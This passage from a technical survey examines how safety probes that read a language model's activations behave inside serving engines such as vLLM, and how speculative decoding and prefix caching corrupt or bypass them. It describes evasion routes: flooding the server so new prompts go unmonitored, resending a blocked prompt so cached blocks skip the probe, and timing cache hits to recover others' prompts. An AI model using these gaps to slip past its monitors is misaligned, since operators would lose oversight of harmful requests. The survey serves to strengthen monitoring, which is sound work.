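Yu and colleagues created such an overload by running only prefill. With a small set of capture points, the overhead was 13% to 32%. With all 325 points, including full attention tables, the run took about seven to eight times as long as without monitoring, and a bigger ring made little difference. PyTorch hooks were even slower.

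DMI-Lib offers two ways to copy less. The operator can disable some capture points before the engine records its graphs, so nothing is copied at those points. The library can also skip some requests when the ring is nearly full. The copy kernel reads a list of rows to keep from memory at every step, so the library can change the list without recording the graphs again. In one overload test, skipping requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%, which would still be too much for most live services.

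By default, DMI-Lib skips nothing and makes the model wait. It also has two rules for skipping requests. One skips the newest first, because older requests are more likely to finish soon with a complete record. This is a poor choice for a safety monitor, because the newest requests are the ones whose prompts the engine is processing, so a harmful prompt that arrives at a busy moment could go unread. An attacker could create such a moment by sending many long prompts. The other rule lets the operator choose which requests to keep, such as those from accounts that a text classifier has already flagged.

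When overloaded, Khatri's queue lost part of every request, whereas DMI-Lib omits whole requests from a step. DMI-Lib's approach has a safety advantage because the operator can tell which users went unmonitored and send their text to a classifier instead.

### Sending out only the verdict

A safety monitor rarely needs the activations themselves on the CPU. If the CUDA graph also computes the probe's score, only that score has to leave the GPU. For 64 requests, the scores total 256 bytes per step, compared with 19 MB for the activations.

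*ProbeX* comes close to this with a custom operation that copies one layer's residual stream to a fixed place in GPU memory. In the test where turning the graphs off added 194% to the time per output token, this operation added about 0%. The copied activations were almost identical to those from Hugging Face's software, and the probe worked as well as it had offline. On XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, the probe ranked a dangerous prompt above a harmless one 99.4% of the time. However, the timing result is for copying only one layer, and nobody outside the project appears to have repeated the test.

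GateWatch, Spanioli and David's system of logical rules, uses sparse autoencoders. These networks turn an activation into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active for any one token. Many features correspond to something a person can name. Computing all of them takes a lot of processing, so GateWatch computes only the ones its rules use, about four per rule.

In one of the paper's examples, a spam rule uses two features, "promotional offer" and "personal address". For the message "Get your free prize", the offer feature has been active at some point and the address feature is inactive at the last token. These give the bits 1 and 0, and the GPU looks up that combination in a small table, where the entry is "spam". A rule with five logic gates has at most six inputs, so its table needs at most 64 entries and fits in a single 64-bit number.

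The rules can share features, so the overhead depends on how many different features they use rather than the number of rules. This is why a thousand rules reduced vLLM's throughput so little and left at least 99.8% of the KV cache available. A thousand small neural networks that read every layer and averaged over the prompt reduced throughput to 81% and the available KV cache to 69%.

GateWatch is less convincing as a classifier. On average, its five-gate rules did 1.2 percentage points worse than a probe that uses all 16,384 features of one layer. The rules did 2.6 points better than the probe on 13 tasks that depend on what a text is about, such as spotting spam, but 5.6 points worse on 11 tasks that depend on how parts of a text relate to one another. Many safety judgements are of this second kind, because whether a reply is harmful depends on the question it answers. When the rules were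 limited to the same layer and token as the probe, their average accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

Blum and colleagues built a more general system, OrigaMI, that records many kinds of monitor in vLLM's CUDA graph. Across nine programs and four models with up to 123 billion parameters, each program running alone reduced throughput by 1.8% on average. Single-layer probes were among the programs that reduced it least, and running six programs together reduced it by 9.7%. The system uses a table of bits to record which program applies to which request, so an operator could run a biology probe for only some of the customers in a batch. It can also switch a program off without restarting the engine, which would take about 30 to 60 seconds.

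A monitor on the GPU can also act sooner. A probe that reports to the CPU can't affect anything until the next step. One of OrigaMI's programs reads layer 12 and, if its condition is met, adds a vector in layers 15 to 23 of the same forward pass that pushes the model towards refusing. In the running example, it could influence the model's choice of token 101. Blum and colleagues measured the speed of this program but not how often it makes the model refuse the right requests.

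OrigaMI and GateWatch come from the same university, the Technion in Israel, and share an author. Their results agree, but they aren't fully independent.

### Why the figures differ

The overheads range from zero to several hundred percent because the tests measured different things.

| Setup | What it reads | Load | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM without graphs (*ProbeX*) | Nothing, or one layer through a hook | One request at a time | Time per output token up 194% |
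| Copy of one layer in the graph (*ProbeX*) | One layer | One request at a time | Time per output token up about 0% |
| vLLM-Lens | One layer, every token | Large batches | About 20% slower |
| DMI-Lib, offline | Seven tensors per layer | Batches in Hugging Face's software | 0.4% to 6.8% slower |
| DMI-Lib, online | Every layer | Moderate traffic in vLLM | About 6% on average |
| OrigaMI, one program | One layer to all layers | As many requests as vLLM can take | Throughput down 1.8% on average |
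| GateWatch, 1,000 rules | Selected features from up to 42 layers | As many requests as vLLM can take | Throughput down 2% to 3% |

Probes can increase latency much more than they reduce throughput, even within one test. In Spanioli and David's experiments, a thousand probes based on larger sets of features reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 26%, but nearly doubled the 99th-percentile time per output token at 8 requests per second. Plain vLLM could handle 11.2 requests per second, so this traffic used 71% of its capacity. With the probes, capacity fell to about 8.2 requests per second, and the same traffic used 97% of it. A server that close to its limit has long queues and large batches, so a moderate loss of throughput causes severe delays.

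An operator should therefore test a monitor at the heaviest load the service must handle, and also with a single user, where the effect of losing CUDA graphs is clearest.

### Models split across several chips

The example model fits on one chip, but the largest models have to be split across several. Engines do this in three main ways, and each puts the activations in different places.

Tensor parallelism divides every layer among the chips. With four chips, each would hold two of the example model's eight key heads and a quarter of each feed-forward block. The chips add up their partial results after attention and again after the feed-forward block. Each chip then has the complete residual stream, so a probe can read it from any chip. vLLM-Lens reads only from the first, because copying from all four would transfer the same numbers four times.

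A probe that reads activations before the chips have added their results together gets only one chip's contribution to the sum. Suppose the feed-forward output should be (0.5, 1) and two chips have computed (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.3). Either vector has the right number of entries and gives a plausible but wrong score. Adding the scores from each chip gives the correct score for a linear probe, as long as its constant term is counted only once, but generally not for a neural-network probe.

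Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. If four chips hold nine layers each, layer 16 exists only on the second chip, and a probe for that layer has to run there. A linear probe that reads all layers needs a contribution from every chip. Each chip could pass the running sum to the next along with the activations, which adds 4 bytes per token to the 8,192 bytes that the chips already exchange.

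In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts these experts on different chips. A token's vector travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results return and are added to the residual stream. A probe on the residual stream needs no special handling if it reads after the results have returned. A probe inside an expert receives only the tokens routed there, mixed with tokens from other users, and has to collect the rest of a request from other chips.

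DMI-Lib runs a separate ring buffer on each chip, so the chips don't have to coordinate during the forward pass. It labels every record with the chip's place in the split so another program can put the pieces together later. That works for research data, but a live monitor has to wait until all the pieces it needs have arrived.

There is little evidence on the overhead. Yu and colleagues measured 1.7% to 3.3% with tensor parallelism on up to four chips, again in Hugging Face's software, and OrigaMI's tests used tensor parallelism on two or eight chips. vLLM-Lens supports all three kinds of split. It has run three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, across four machines with four H100s each. That run processed 371 test conversations in under four and a half minutes, but there is no timing for the same run without the probes, so the overhead at that scale is unknown.

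## Speculative decoding: draft tokens, rejected tokens and the monitor's state

In ordinary decoding, every row of a step belongs to a token in the reply. With speculative decoding, some rows belong to draft tokens that the engine later discards, so a probe that scores every row also scores text that never appears in the reply.

### Drafting and checking

Because memory limits the speed of decode, a chip can often process five tokens in about the time it needs for one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a fast method, the drafter, propose a few tokens, which the served model then processes in one forward pass. This pass gives the model's own prediction at each position, and the engine accepts draft tokens from left to right until it rejects one. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, credit the method to Leviathan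 and colleagues, who first published it in 2022, and to Chen and colleagues, who followed in 2023.

*Vegas* (2026) gives a simple example. The drafter proposes "The", "cat" and "sit". The served model accepts the first two and replaces "sit" with "sat". The engine discards the word the model predicted to follow "sit". In the next step the model accepts all three drafts, so its prediction for the next position, a full stop, is also valid and is kept as a "bonus" token.

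When the served model samples its tokens, acceptance is random too. If the drafter gave a token probability *q* and the served model gives it probability *p*, the engine accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, the engine samples a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(*p* − *q*, 0).

Suppose only the tokens A and B are possible. The drafter gives A 60% and B 40%, while the served model gives A 30% and B 70%. The drafter proposes A 60% of the time and the engine accepts half of these proposals, so A appears 30% of the time. The engine accepts every proposed B and replaces each rejected A with B, so B appears 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. The output matches the served model's distribution exactly, however poor the drafter is.

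A poor drafter only makes the method slower. If the engine accepts each draft with probability *a*, independently of the others, then at least *i* drafts survive with probability *a*^*i*. Each step also yields one token from the served model itself, so with *k* drafts the expected number of tokens per step is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is 3.36. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip that takes over the drafting, measures drafters by the same quantity, the "accepted length".

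After the first token, the running example needs about 152 steps for its reply instead of 511. If a step still takes 20 ms, the reply takes 3.0 seconds instead of 10.2. If drafting adds 4 ms per step, the total would be 3.6 seconds. The gain also shrinks in large batches, where the chip starts to run out of spare computing capacity for the extra rows. Schmitt-Ulms puts the usual speed-up at two to five times, mainly for small batches.

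### Where the drafts come from

The drafter can be a separate small model, but many current drafters use the served model's activations. EAGLE-3 is a one-layer draft head that reads hidden states from three layers of the served model, according to AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework*. Developers usually train this head after the served model is finished.

With multi-token prediction (MTP), developers train the draft head together with the model from the start. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Preview among the models that come with such a head. The head combines the served model's last hidden state with the next token to guess the token after that. To guess further ahead, it has to use its own output in place of hidden states that the served model hasn't computed yet.

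The simplest drafters use no model. Prompt lookup finds an earlier passage that matches the latest words and proposes the text that followed it. This works well when a reply quotes the user's document.

The methods change quickly. Posts by vLLM (2026) from October and November mention two newer drafters, DSpark and DFlash2, and "adaptive verification", which predicts how likely the served model is to accept a draft. If the engine uses such predictions to decide how many drafts to check, the number of rows per request will vary from step to step, so a monitor can't assume a fixed number.

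### Five rows, three of them valid

Suppose the served model has just generated the 100th token of its reply to request A, and the drafter proposes four more. The served model's next forward pass has five rows, one for each proposed token and one for the 100th token, whose activations have not yet been computed. The model accepts two of the four proposed tokens.

| Row | Position | Token | Probe score | Moving average if every row counts |
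|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,291 | Reply token 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 8,292 | Draft of token 101, accepted | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8,293 | Draft of token 102, accepted | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8,294 | Draft of token 103, rejected | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8,295 | Draft of token 104, discarded | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The moving average starts at 0.2 and gives each new score a weight of 0.5. It should end at 0.3, but it ends at 0.75 if the probe counts the last two rows. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would then abort a harmless reply.

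This could easily happen when the served model refuses a request. A drafter with less safety training might propose the start of a helpful answer where the served model writes an apology. The last two rows then hold the served model's activations for an answer it did not give.

Such an error fades from a moving average within a few tokens, but about 1.6 new rejected rows arrive per step at the acceptance rate above. Rejected rows with low scores can also hide harm by pulling the average down. A running maximum should be 0.4 after this step, but it becomes 0.9 and cannot fall until the request ends. Spanioli and David's system has bits that record whether a feature has occurred anywhere in the text. One rejected row could set such a bit, and two could set the bit for "at least twice". These bits would also stay set until the request ends, unless the system restores the earlier values.

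Over the whole reply, the model computes about 760 rows for 511 tokens, so about 250 rows belong to rejected text. If a probe has the same error rate as the token-level guard considered earlier, one in 1,000, scoring the rejected rows as well raises the chance of a false alarm during the reply from 40% to 53%. The true increase could be larger, because the served model assigns lower probability to rejected drafts.

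Rejected drafts also cause errors if a probe skips positions it has already read, a rule that prevents it from counting tokens twice after vLLM recomputes a cache. In the next step, the real token 103 arrives at position 8,294, where the probe has already read the rejected draft, so the probe would skip the real token and keep the rejected one's score.

Khatri's method of labelling rows doesn't solve this either. It would correctly assign all five rows to request A but label the drafts as reply tokens 101 to 104. Khatri's paper doesn't discuss speculative decoding.

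### Undoing the rejected rows

The engine also has to remove rejected tokens from the served model's own state. *ReplaySSM* (2026) explains that this is easy with attention, because the KV cache holds separate entries for each token and the engine only has to move a pointer back to the last accepted one. Some newer models instead merge all earlier tokens into a single running state, which the engine can't easily reverse. For these models, vLLM saves a copy of the state after each draft token and picks the one that matches the accepted text.

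Most probes resemble the second kind of model, since they also merge earlier tokens into a few numbers. But copies of these numbers take up very little memory. A MultiMax probe with ten heads stores 40 bytes per request, so five copies take 200 bytes. In the example, the monitor would keep the copy made after row 2.

Even more simply, a linear probe can store the five scores until the engine has accepted or rejected the draft tokens, then update its average with the first three.

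Waiting for verification matters most for probes that run on the GPU. A probe on layer 16 produces its score before the forward pass ends, but the engine accepts or rejects draft tokens only after the last layer. If the recorded CUDA graph also updates the probe's stored average or maximum, the update comes too early. The graph should write the new values to a temporary buffer, and a later operation should copy the valid ones into the probe's stored state.

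*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that would need this kind of correction. The monitor reads hidden states as the model generates a reply, estimates the risk of upcoming harm and smooths its scores with a moving average. The paper defines the method for ordinary decoding, where every hidden state belongs to the reply.

### Similar faults in real engines

No published study appears to have measured how often rejected rows mislead a safety probe, so the size of the problem on live traffic is unknown. The analysis above is based on how the engines work. But Ding and colleagues found the same two kinds of fault in a related component, so the risk is more than theoretical.

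Logits processors change the model's token probabilities before the engine picks a token, for example to enforce a minimum length. A processor should receive only the text before the position it is working on, and any state it keeps should match that text. In tests, llama-cpp-python, a package for running models on ordinary computers, also passed processors draft tokens that the model hadn't yet checked. One test processor allowed different tokens at odd and even positions. A forbidden token appeared in 12% of 200,000 runs with speculative decoding on, and in none with it off.

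In Hugging Face's software, some processors updated their state for draft tokens and never undid the change. On a small trained model, Ding and colleagues found that the first token came from a chosen set 80% of the time in ordinary decoding but only 14% of the time with prompt lookup. When they gave the processor the correct history, the figure rose to 81%. They chose the prompt because a pilot test showed a strong effect, and most of their other tests used tiny models with random weights, so the results don't show how common such errors are in practice.

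Some of the faults affected safety settings directly. In an older version of vLLM (0.8.5), lists of banned words didn't work properly under speculation, so an operator who turned it on to save money could have disabled a word filter without noticing. Ding and colleagues read the code of version 0.30.0 and found that, for four of the five faults they tested, vLLM had either fixed the problem or now refuses to combine the affected setting with speculation.

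Tests can miss these faults too. In one of Ding and colleagues' setups, the drafter never proposed a token, so no speculation took place even though it was enabled in the settings. Anyone who tests a monitor with speculative decoding should check that the engine actually rejects draft tokens.

A safety monitor that only reads is simpler to run than a logits processor, because it can wait until the engine has accepted or rejected each draft token. The processor has to run before that decision because its output affects it.

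If the engine works correctly, text classifiers don't have this problem because rejected drafts never reach them. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested whether a drafter can still make replies less safe. It ran Llama and Qwen models in vLLM on four safety benchmarks, with some deliberately adversarial drafters, and found no detectable change in the safety of the replies. At temperature zero the model always picks its most likely token, so this result doesn't cover the random sampling that most assistants use.

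### Replies that arrive in bursts

Speculative decoding also changes the timing. A step in the example yields between one and five tokens, and the user receives them together.

This lets more tokens through before a late abort takes effect. vLLM needs at least one more step to stop a request, and with four draft tokens that step can yield five tokens instead of one. An asynchronous monitor that takes 250 ms lets about 13 tokens through without speculative decoding, and about 42, nearly a tenth of the reply, at 3.36 tokens per step.

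However, speculative decoding can help an inline probe. In ordinary decoding, a streamed token usually reaches the user before the probe can score it, but a draft token already has activations when the engine accepts it. In the example step, the probe has scored tokens 101 and 102 when the engine is about to release tokens 101, 102 and 103. If token 102 had scored 0.9, the server could have held it back. If the server waits for the probe, then at the acceptance rate above, the probe would score about 70% of reply tokens before the user receives them.

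Speculative decoding leaves text classifiers less time per chunk, because a 32-token chunk fills in about 190 ms instead of 640. If the server holds each chunk for a 50 ms check, the user sees the first text after about 240 ms instead of 690. But the smallest chunk the classifier can keep up with grows from three tokens to about nine.

With speculative decoding, the served model averages 6 ms per token instead of 20, so a guard that reads every token can fall behind. A guard that needs 10 ms per token would finish about two seconds after the reply. It can avoid this by reading each burst of tokens in a single forward pass, much as the served model checks its draft tokens.

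A burst can also skip the point where a check should happen. If the software runs a check only when the token count is exactly 32, a burst that takes the count from 31 to 34 skips the check. Ding and colleagues found a fault of this type in Hugging Face's software, which sometimes kept generating after a phrase that should have ended the reply, because the phrase ended mid-burst. A filter for banned phrases needs to check every position in a burst.

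The pattern of bursts can reveal information. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* cites work by Wei and colleagues, who used the timing of such traffic to identify what users had typed. A server that releases text in fixed-size chunks, after checking each one, would probably hide some of this pattern.

### Why a probe on the drafter isn't enough

The drafter runs first and is much smaller than the served model, so a probe on it might take less compute. But the drafter's activations reflect its own predictions, and the served model may write something else. A probe trained on the served model also won't work on the drafter, because the two models represent text differently.

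The drafter's activations are also less stable. According to vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026), as an EAGLE drafter predicts further ahead, it attends more to its own draft tokens and its hidden states grow in magnitude. A probe might therefore score the same token differently depending on whether it is drafted first or fourth. Prompt lookup has no drafter activations to read.

An operator can also replace the drafter or turn it off at any time, because it doesn't affect what the model writes and users will notice only a change in speed. A probe that depends on the drafter would then stop working properly, and nothing in the replies would show it.

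Zhang and colleagues found a better way to use a draft head. Their method runs the served model's hidden states through the draft head to classify the text. The head normally combines the latest hidden state with the next token. They replace that token with a learned vector, which in effect switches the head from predicting the next token to detecting harmful text. A linear classifier then labels the text based on the head's output. Training changes only the vector and the classifier, which together had 8,200 parameters in one test.

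The draft head already has keys and values for the whole text, so it can attend to all of it. In a test with personal data hidden in long documents, a small neural network given a single averaged vector was right 72% of the time. The new method and a MultiMax probe were both right every time, but the test had only 100 documents.

The results on unsafe prompts are more mixed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the Nemotron safety prompts |
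|---|---|
| Best draft-head classifier, Qwen3.5-9B | 78.2% |
| MultiMax probe, Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5% |
| Best draft-head classifier, MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.8% |
| MultiMax probe, MiniCPM4.1-8B | 67.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.3% |

The comparison with the two guard models favors the probes because Zhang and colleagues trained them on prompts from the same collection. A test on WildGuardMix is more informative because none of the probes were trained on it. On that test, a draft-head classifier for Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.0%, while MultiMax fell to 69.0%. MiniCPM uses an EAGLE-3 head and Qwen uses an MTP head, but the models also differ in other ways, so the type of head may not explain the lower scores.

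The method also avoids rejected rows because it runs after the served model has checked the drafts and reads only accepted text. It discards its own temporary keys and values. Zhang and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible but give no timings. Running a one-layer head once more per step would add roughly 3% to the computation for one token in a 36-layer model. An operator who replaces the draft head would have to retrain the classifier.

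### vLLM's hidden-state extraction

Drafters like EAGLE-3 need hidden states from the served model, so engines already have a fast way to collect them. vLLM also uses this method to save hidden states to files, a built-in feature that Schmitt-Ulms explains.

1. The operator chooses which layers to save and sets up a dummy draft model.
2. vLLM sends the hidden states to the dummy model, just as it would to an EAGLE-3 drafter.
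3. The dummy model stores them in its own KV cache without computing anything.
4. A KV connector, the interface that vLLM also uses to move caches between machines, writes them to disk.

vLLM manages this memory like any other KV cache, so the hidden states stay matched to the right request. Four layers of the example model take 33 KB per token, which adds 22% to the memory each request needs.

At first the feature saved only prompt tokens. vLLM's earlier documentation lists no option to save others, and DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the developers of a rival tool, still describes the feature this way. The current version of vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* adds a per-request setting, off by default, that also saves the reply's tokens. With this setting on, the file for the running example would take 285 MB.

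The feature probably can't run alongside real speculation. The operator turns it on by naming it as the speculative method, where a drafter's name would go. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, it doesn't speculate. Its "draft" is the token that the served model has just chosen, which always passes the check. The documentation doesn't describe a way to combine the feature with real speculation. In the example, an operator who turned on extraction would give up the speed-up, and the reply would again take about 10 seconds.

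The operator also has to turn off chunked prefill, which brings back the generation stalls that chunked prefill prevents. The file is meant for training and later analysis, and the feature does not evaluate a probe or stop a reply.

Extraction could still be useful for rechecking suspicious exchanges. The operator could leave speculation on for live traffic and send the text of those exchanges to a separate server that runs extraction. At the prefill speed assumed earlier, reprocessing all 8,704 tokens of the example would take about a third of a second. The second server would receive only the final text, so its files would contain no rejected drafts.

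## KV-cache sharing: prompt tokens that are not computed again

Prefix caching leaves a probe without activations for part of the prompt, whereas speculative decoding gives it activations for text that never reaches the reply. In the running example, the engine loads the cached keys and values for the 6,144-token system prompt and runs the model only on the 2,048 new tokens, so a probe meant to read every prompt token reads only a quarter of them.

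### How an engine finds text it has already processed

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same cache entries up to the first difference. vLLM divides each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each block. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), the hash covers the block's tokens, the hash of the preceding blocks, and identifiers such as the adapter in use (a small set of extra weights that customises a model). If a block's hash matches, all the text before it matches too. In the example, the scheduler finds the first 384 blocks in the cache and starts computing at block 385.

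This local cache belongs to one worker (one running copy of the engine) and helps only requests that the gateway sends there. A shared cache tier keeps keys and values in storage outside the workers. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a worker doesn't find a prefix locally, software called a connector computes a second key and looks it up in the shared store. The system prompt's entries take up 906 MB. Loading them over a 50 GB/s link takes 18 ms, compared with about 225 ms to compute them.

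OpenAI turns caching on by default for the models that support it and discounts reused tokens by up to 95%, so customers have good reason to reuse as much text as they can. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, only 19% of the prompt tokens that engines processed were new, and a perfect cache could have supplied the rest. As caches improve, engines will process fewer prompt tokens, so probes that read every processed token will see less of the prompt.

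### What a last-token probe can still read

Cache sharing has almost no effect on a probe that reads the last prompt token. The engine always computes that token, because it can't start the reply without it. In every layer, attention at the last token uses the keys and values of all 8,191 earlier tokens, whether the engine has just computed them or loaded them from the cache. Information about a harmful request in the cached text can therefore still reach the last token.

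*ProbeX*, which copies activations out from inside the CUDA graph, tested this with SGLang's cache. The last token's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99997 to the reference, an angle of less than half a degree. But on a workload with shared prefixes, monitors that read tokens inside the prompt missed 94.4% of the prompt.

The second figure, 94.4%, means that the engine loaded about 17 tokens for every one it computed. This share depends mainly on the workload. It would be 75% in the running example and zero in a service where prompts have nothing in common. A share as high as 94.4% is plausible, though. In a sample response from OpenAI, 1,920 of 2,006 prompt tokens, or 96%, came from the cache. Because the figure is a share of tokens, it doesn't show how many attacks a probe would miss. *ProbeX* found the same pattern in three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it didn't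 test any company's deployed classifier.

The simplest repair is to ignore the cache and compute every prompt in full. In *ProbeX*'s test, this reduced throughput by a factor of about 2.2. The running example gives a similar result. With 64 requests in the batch, decode takes about 160 ms of engine time per request (511 steps × 20 ms / 64). Prefill adds 75 ms with the cache and 300 ms without it:

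(160 + 300) / (160 + 75) = 1.96

The operator would need almost twice as many chips for the same traffic.

Loading a prefix from the cache and recomputing it give slightly different numbers, probably because the chip does the additions in a different order. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that turning prefix caching on changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. A probe's score changes very little, but a prompt whose score is close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next.

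### When unread text is a real gap

In the example, the gap seems harmless while only the system prompt is cached, because the company wrote that prompt and can check it once. If the user then asks a follow-up question of 50 tokens, the cache also holds the whole first exchange, including the pages the user pasted. The probe now reads only about 50 of the prompt's 8,754 tokens, or 0.6%. Whether this is dangerous depends on which monitors, if any, have already read the cached text.

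If the same version of the probe has already scored the cached tokens, scoring them again would give the same results. But a probe's state normally disappears when its request ends, so a probe that averages over the prompt gives different results depending on which tokens are cached. Suppose system-prompt tokens score −3 and the user's tokens score −1. The average is −2.5 over the full prompt but −1 over the new tokens alone. With a threshold of −1.5, set on full prompts, the probe would flag every request that used the cache.

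Losing the state can also let a blocked prompt through when the user sends it again, even if the user knows nothing about the probe. Suppose a MultiMax probe detects a harmful passage and the engine aborts the request. According to *Inside the Trap* (2026), a freed cache block in vLLM 0.32.0 keeps its hash until the engine reuses its memory. If the user resends the prompt before then, the engine can load nearly all of it from the cache. A new MultiMax probe starts with no maximum and processes only the last few tokens, so it misses the harmful passage.

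If an older version of the probe read the text, the operator misses whatever the new version can detect and the old one couldn't. This can matter a great deal, because operators often update a probe in response to a new attack. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it said that it cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. Most conversations would drop out of such a cache soon after an update. A system prompt in constant use might stay cached indefinitely, but the operator can run the new probe on it separately.

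The gap is largest when no probe has run on the text's activations at all. This can happen if a worker without a probe computed the prefix and put it in a shared tier, or if a monitored worker's asynchronous probe had a full queue and the activations were discarded. Without the cache, the model would recompute those activations at the next message, and the probe could run on them then. The cache prevents this for as long as the entries last.

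Text classifiers outside the engine have none of these problems, because the gateway still has the full prompt as text.

### Storing the probe's state with each block

Recomputing everything is wasteful if the probe has already processed the prefix. The engine could instead store the probe's state at the end of each block, next to the block's keys and values. Like the keys and values, the state depends only on the text up to that point, so the same hash can identify all of them. When a new request matches 384 blocks, the probe loads the state from block 384 and continues with the first new token.

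In the example with the shifted average, the stored state would be a total of −18,432 and a count of 6,144. The 2,048 new tokens bring these to −20,480 and 8,192, so the average is −2.5 again. With a MultiMax probe, the maximum from the blocked prompt is restored with the cache, so the second attempt is blocked too.

A block's keys and values take up 2.36 MB. In the table, each probe's state includes 8 extra bytes to identify the probe's version, and probes with heads are again assumed to have ten.

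| Probe | Stored per block | Added to the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the text | 16 bytes | 0.0007% |
| Linear, moving average and highest so far | 16 bytes | 0.0007% |
| MultiMax | 48 bytes | 0.002% |
| Attention | 88 bytes | 0.004% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | About 0.8 KB | 0.03% |
| Retrained copy of the final layer | 66 KB | 2.8% |

The attention probe needs 34 KB of stored state for the whole system prompt, and a last-token probe needs none. The method doesn't suit probes that compare tokens with one another, because their state grows with the text.

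The engine has to save the state at every block boundary because a later prompt may share only part of the text. A prefill step with 1,985 prompt tokens crosses about 124 boundaries, so the probe has to output its running totals at each one as well as at the end of the step. If the probe missed any token in a block, the engine should store no state for that block or any after it.

It is better to store the state than a verdict, because an operator who lowers the threshold can then apply the new one to old entries immediately. New probe weights make the old state useless, so the version number is necessary. When the versions differ, the engine can treat the block as missing and compute it again. In the example, this delays one request by about 225 ms, and later requests on that worker use the new state.

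The arithmetic doesn't include the overhead of keeping these records in a live engine, but related software suggests that keeping them is practical. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a tool that looks for faults in how engines handle the KV cache. The tool keeps its own records about the cache and attaches to vLLM and SGLang as a plugin, without changes to either engine.

### Where the entries in a shared tier came from

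A shared tier needs more information about its entries, because they may come from a worker with different settings. Song and colleagues call this information "provenance". They examined three vLLM connectors and found that all of them identify entries by the text and a few facts about the model, such as its name. The keys omit the adapter, the version of the weights and their number format, though each affects the result.

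The errors can be large. In one test with two adapters that gave opposite labels to film reviews, one adapter's accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when it received keys and values computed by the other, and no error message appeared. But a change in the weights' number format had no significant effect on accuracy. For a last-token probe, such a mix-up removes the advantage described above, because the probe's input would combine one model's processing of the prefix with another's processing of the new text, a combination absent from its training data.

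A worker that has just started has an empty local cache, so it looks up every prefix in the shared store. If operators install a new probe by restarting workers one at a time, the restarted workers load KV-cache entries for text that workers with the old probe have already processed. The new probe would therefore not check that text.

How often workers load cache entries from a different kind of worker depends on routing. Song and colleagues tested four workers, two using each of two number formats, with 32 system prompts. When the router spread requests evenly, 10% of requests loaded entries from a worker using the other format. When it kept sending similar requests to the same worker, almost none did. If two of the four workers had no probe, a similar share of requests might contain text that no probe had read.

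Song and colleagues propose that two configurations must have different cache keys if they produce different attention keys and values, or if the operator doesn't allow them to share entries. They applied this rule to five properties, and finding an entry took at most 0.34 ms longer, less than the normal variation between runs. The probe's version isn't one of the five, but the design accepts any property that has the same name on every worker. A fingerprint of the probe's weights would work better than a file name, because SGLang's shared cache kept serving old entries after the researchers replaced an adapter's weights under the same name.

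Putting the probe's version in the key is simpler than storing its state, but each probe update then makes the whole existing cache unusable for the new version. A version in the key also doesn't restore the probe's running average or maximum. An operator with a busy shared tier would probably want to put the model's provenance in the key and the probe's state and version in the entry.

### Why providers separate customers' caches

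A cache can also reveal what other people have written. A prompt that matches a cached prefix gets its first token sooner, so an attacker can send guesses and time the replies. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) found that the difference is easiest to measure with long prefixes, large models and lightly loaded servers, and that waiting times hide it under heavy load.

vLLM lets an operator add a secret value, called a salt, to the hash so that customers with different salts can't use each other's entries. None of the three connectors that Song and colleagues examined passes the salt on to the shared tier. In their test, an attacker on another worker could pick out the victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time. The same omission would defeat an operator who used the salt to separate entries by probe version.

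Providers therefore limit sharing. OpenAI doesn't share prompt caches between organisations, and Cerebras, which makes AI chips and hosts models on them, reuses blocks only within one organisation. Google Cloud keeps each project's cache separate for Claude models on its platform. Anthropic also gives each model its own cache, so switching models in its coding tool means computing the whole request again.

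Separation also helps monitors, because the model processes each customer's text at least once in that customer's own requests. If a company separated the caches of individual users, a probe would read all 8,192 tokens of each user's first request. However, separation requires more computation. Pennas and colleagues built a system that isolates only prefixes with suspicious reuse patterns, and it reused up to 70% more of the cache than full separation by user.

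| Cause of the gap | Effect on the probe | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe read the text, but its state is gone | Averages shift and earlier peaks disappear | Store the state with each block |
| An older probe read the text | The new probe never scores it | Compare versions and recompute once |
| No probe read the text, or a queue discarded part of it | The text has no score | Treat blocks without a stored state as missing |
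| A different model version or adapter computed the entries | Its input is unlike its training data | Put the model's full provenance in the shared key |

### Typos, and a suffix that the user never sees

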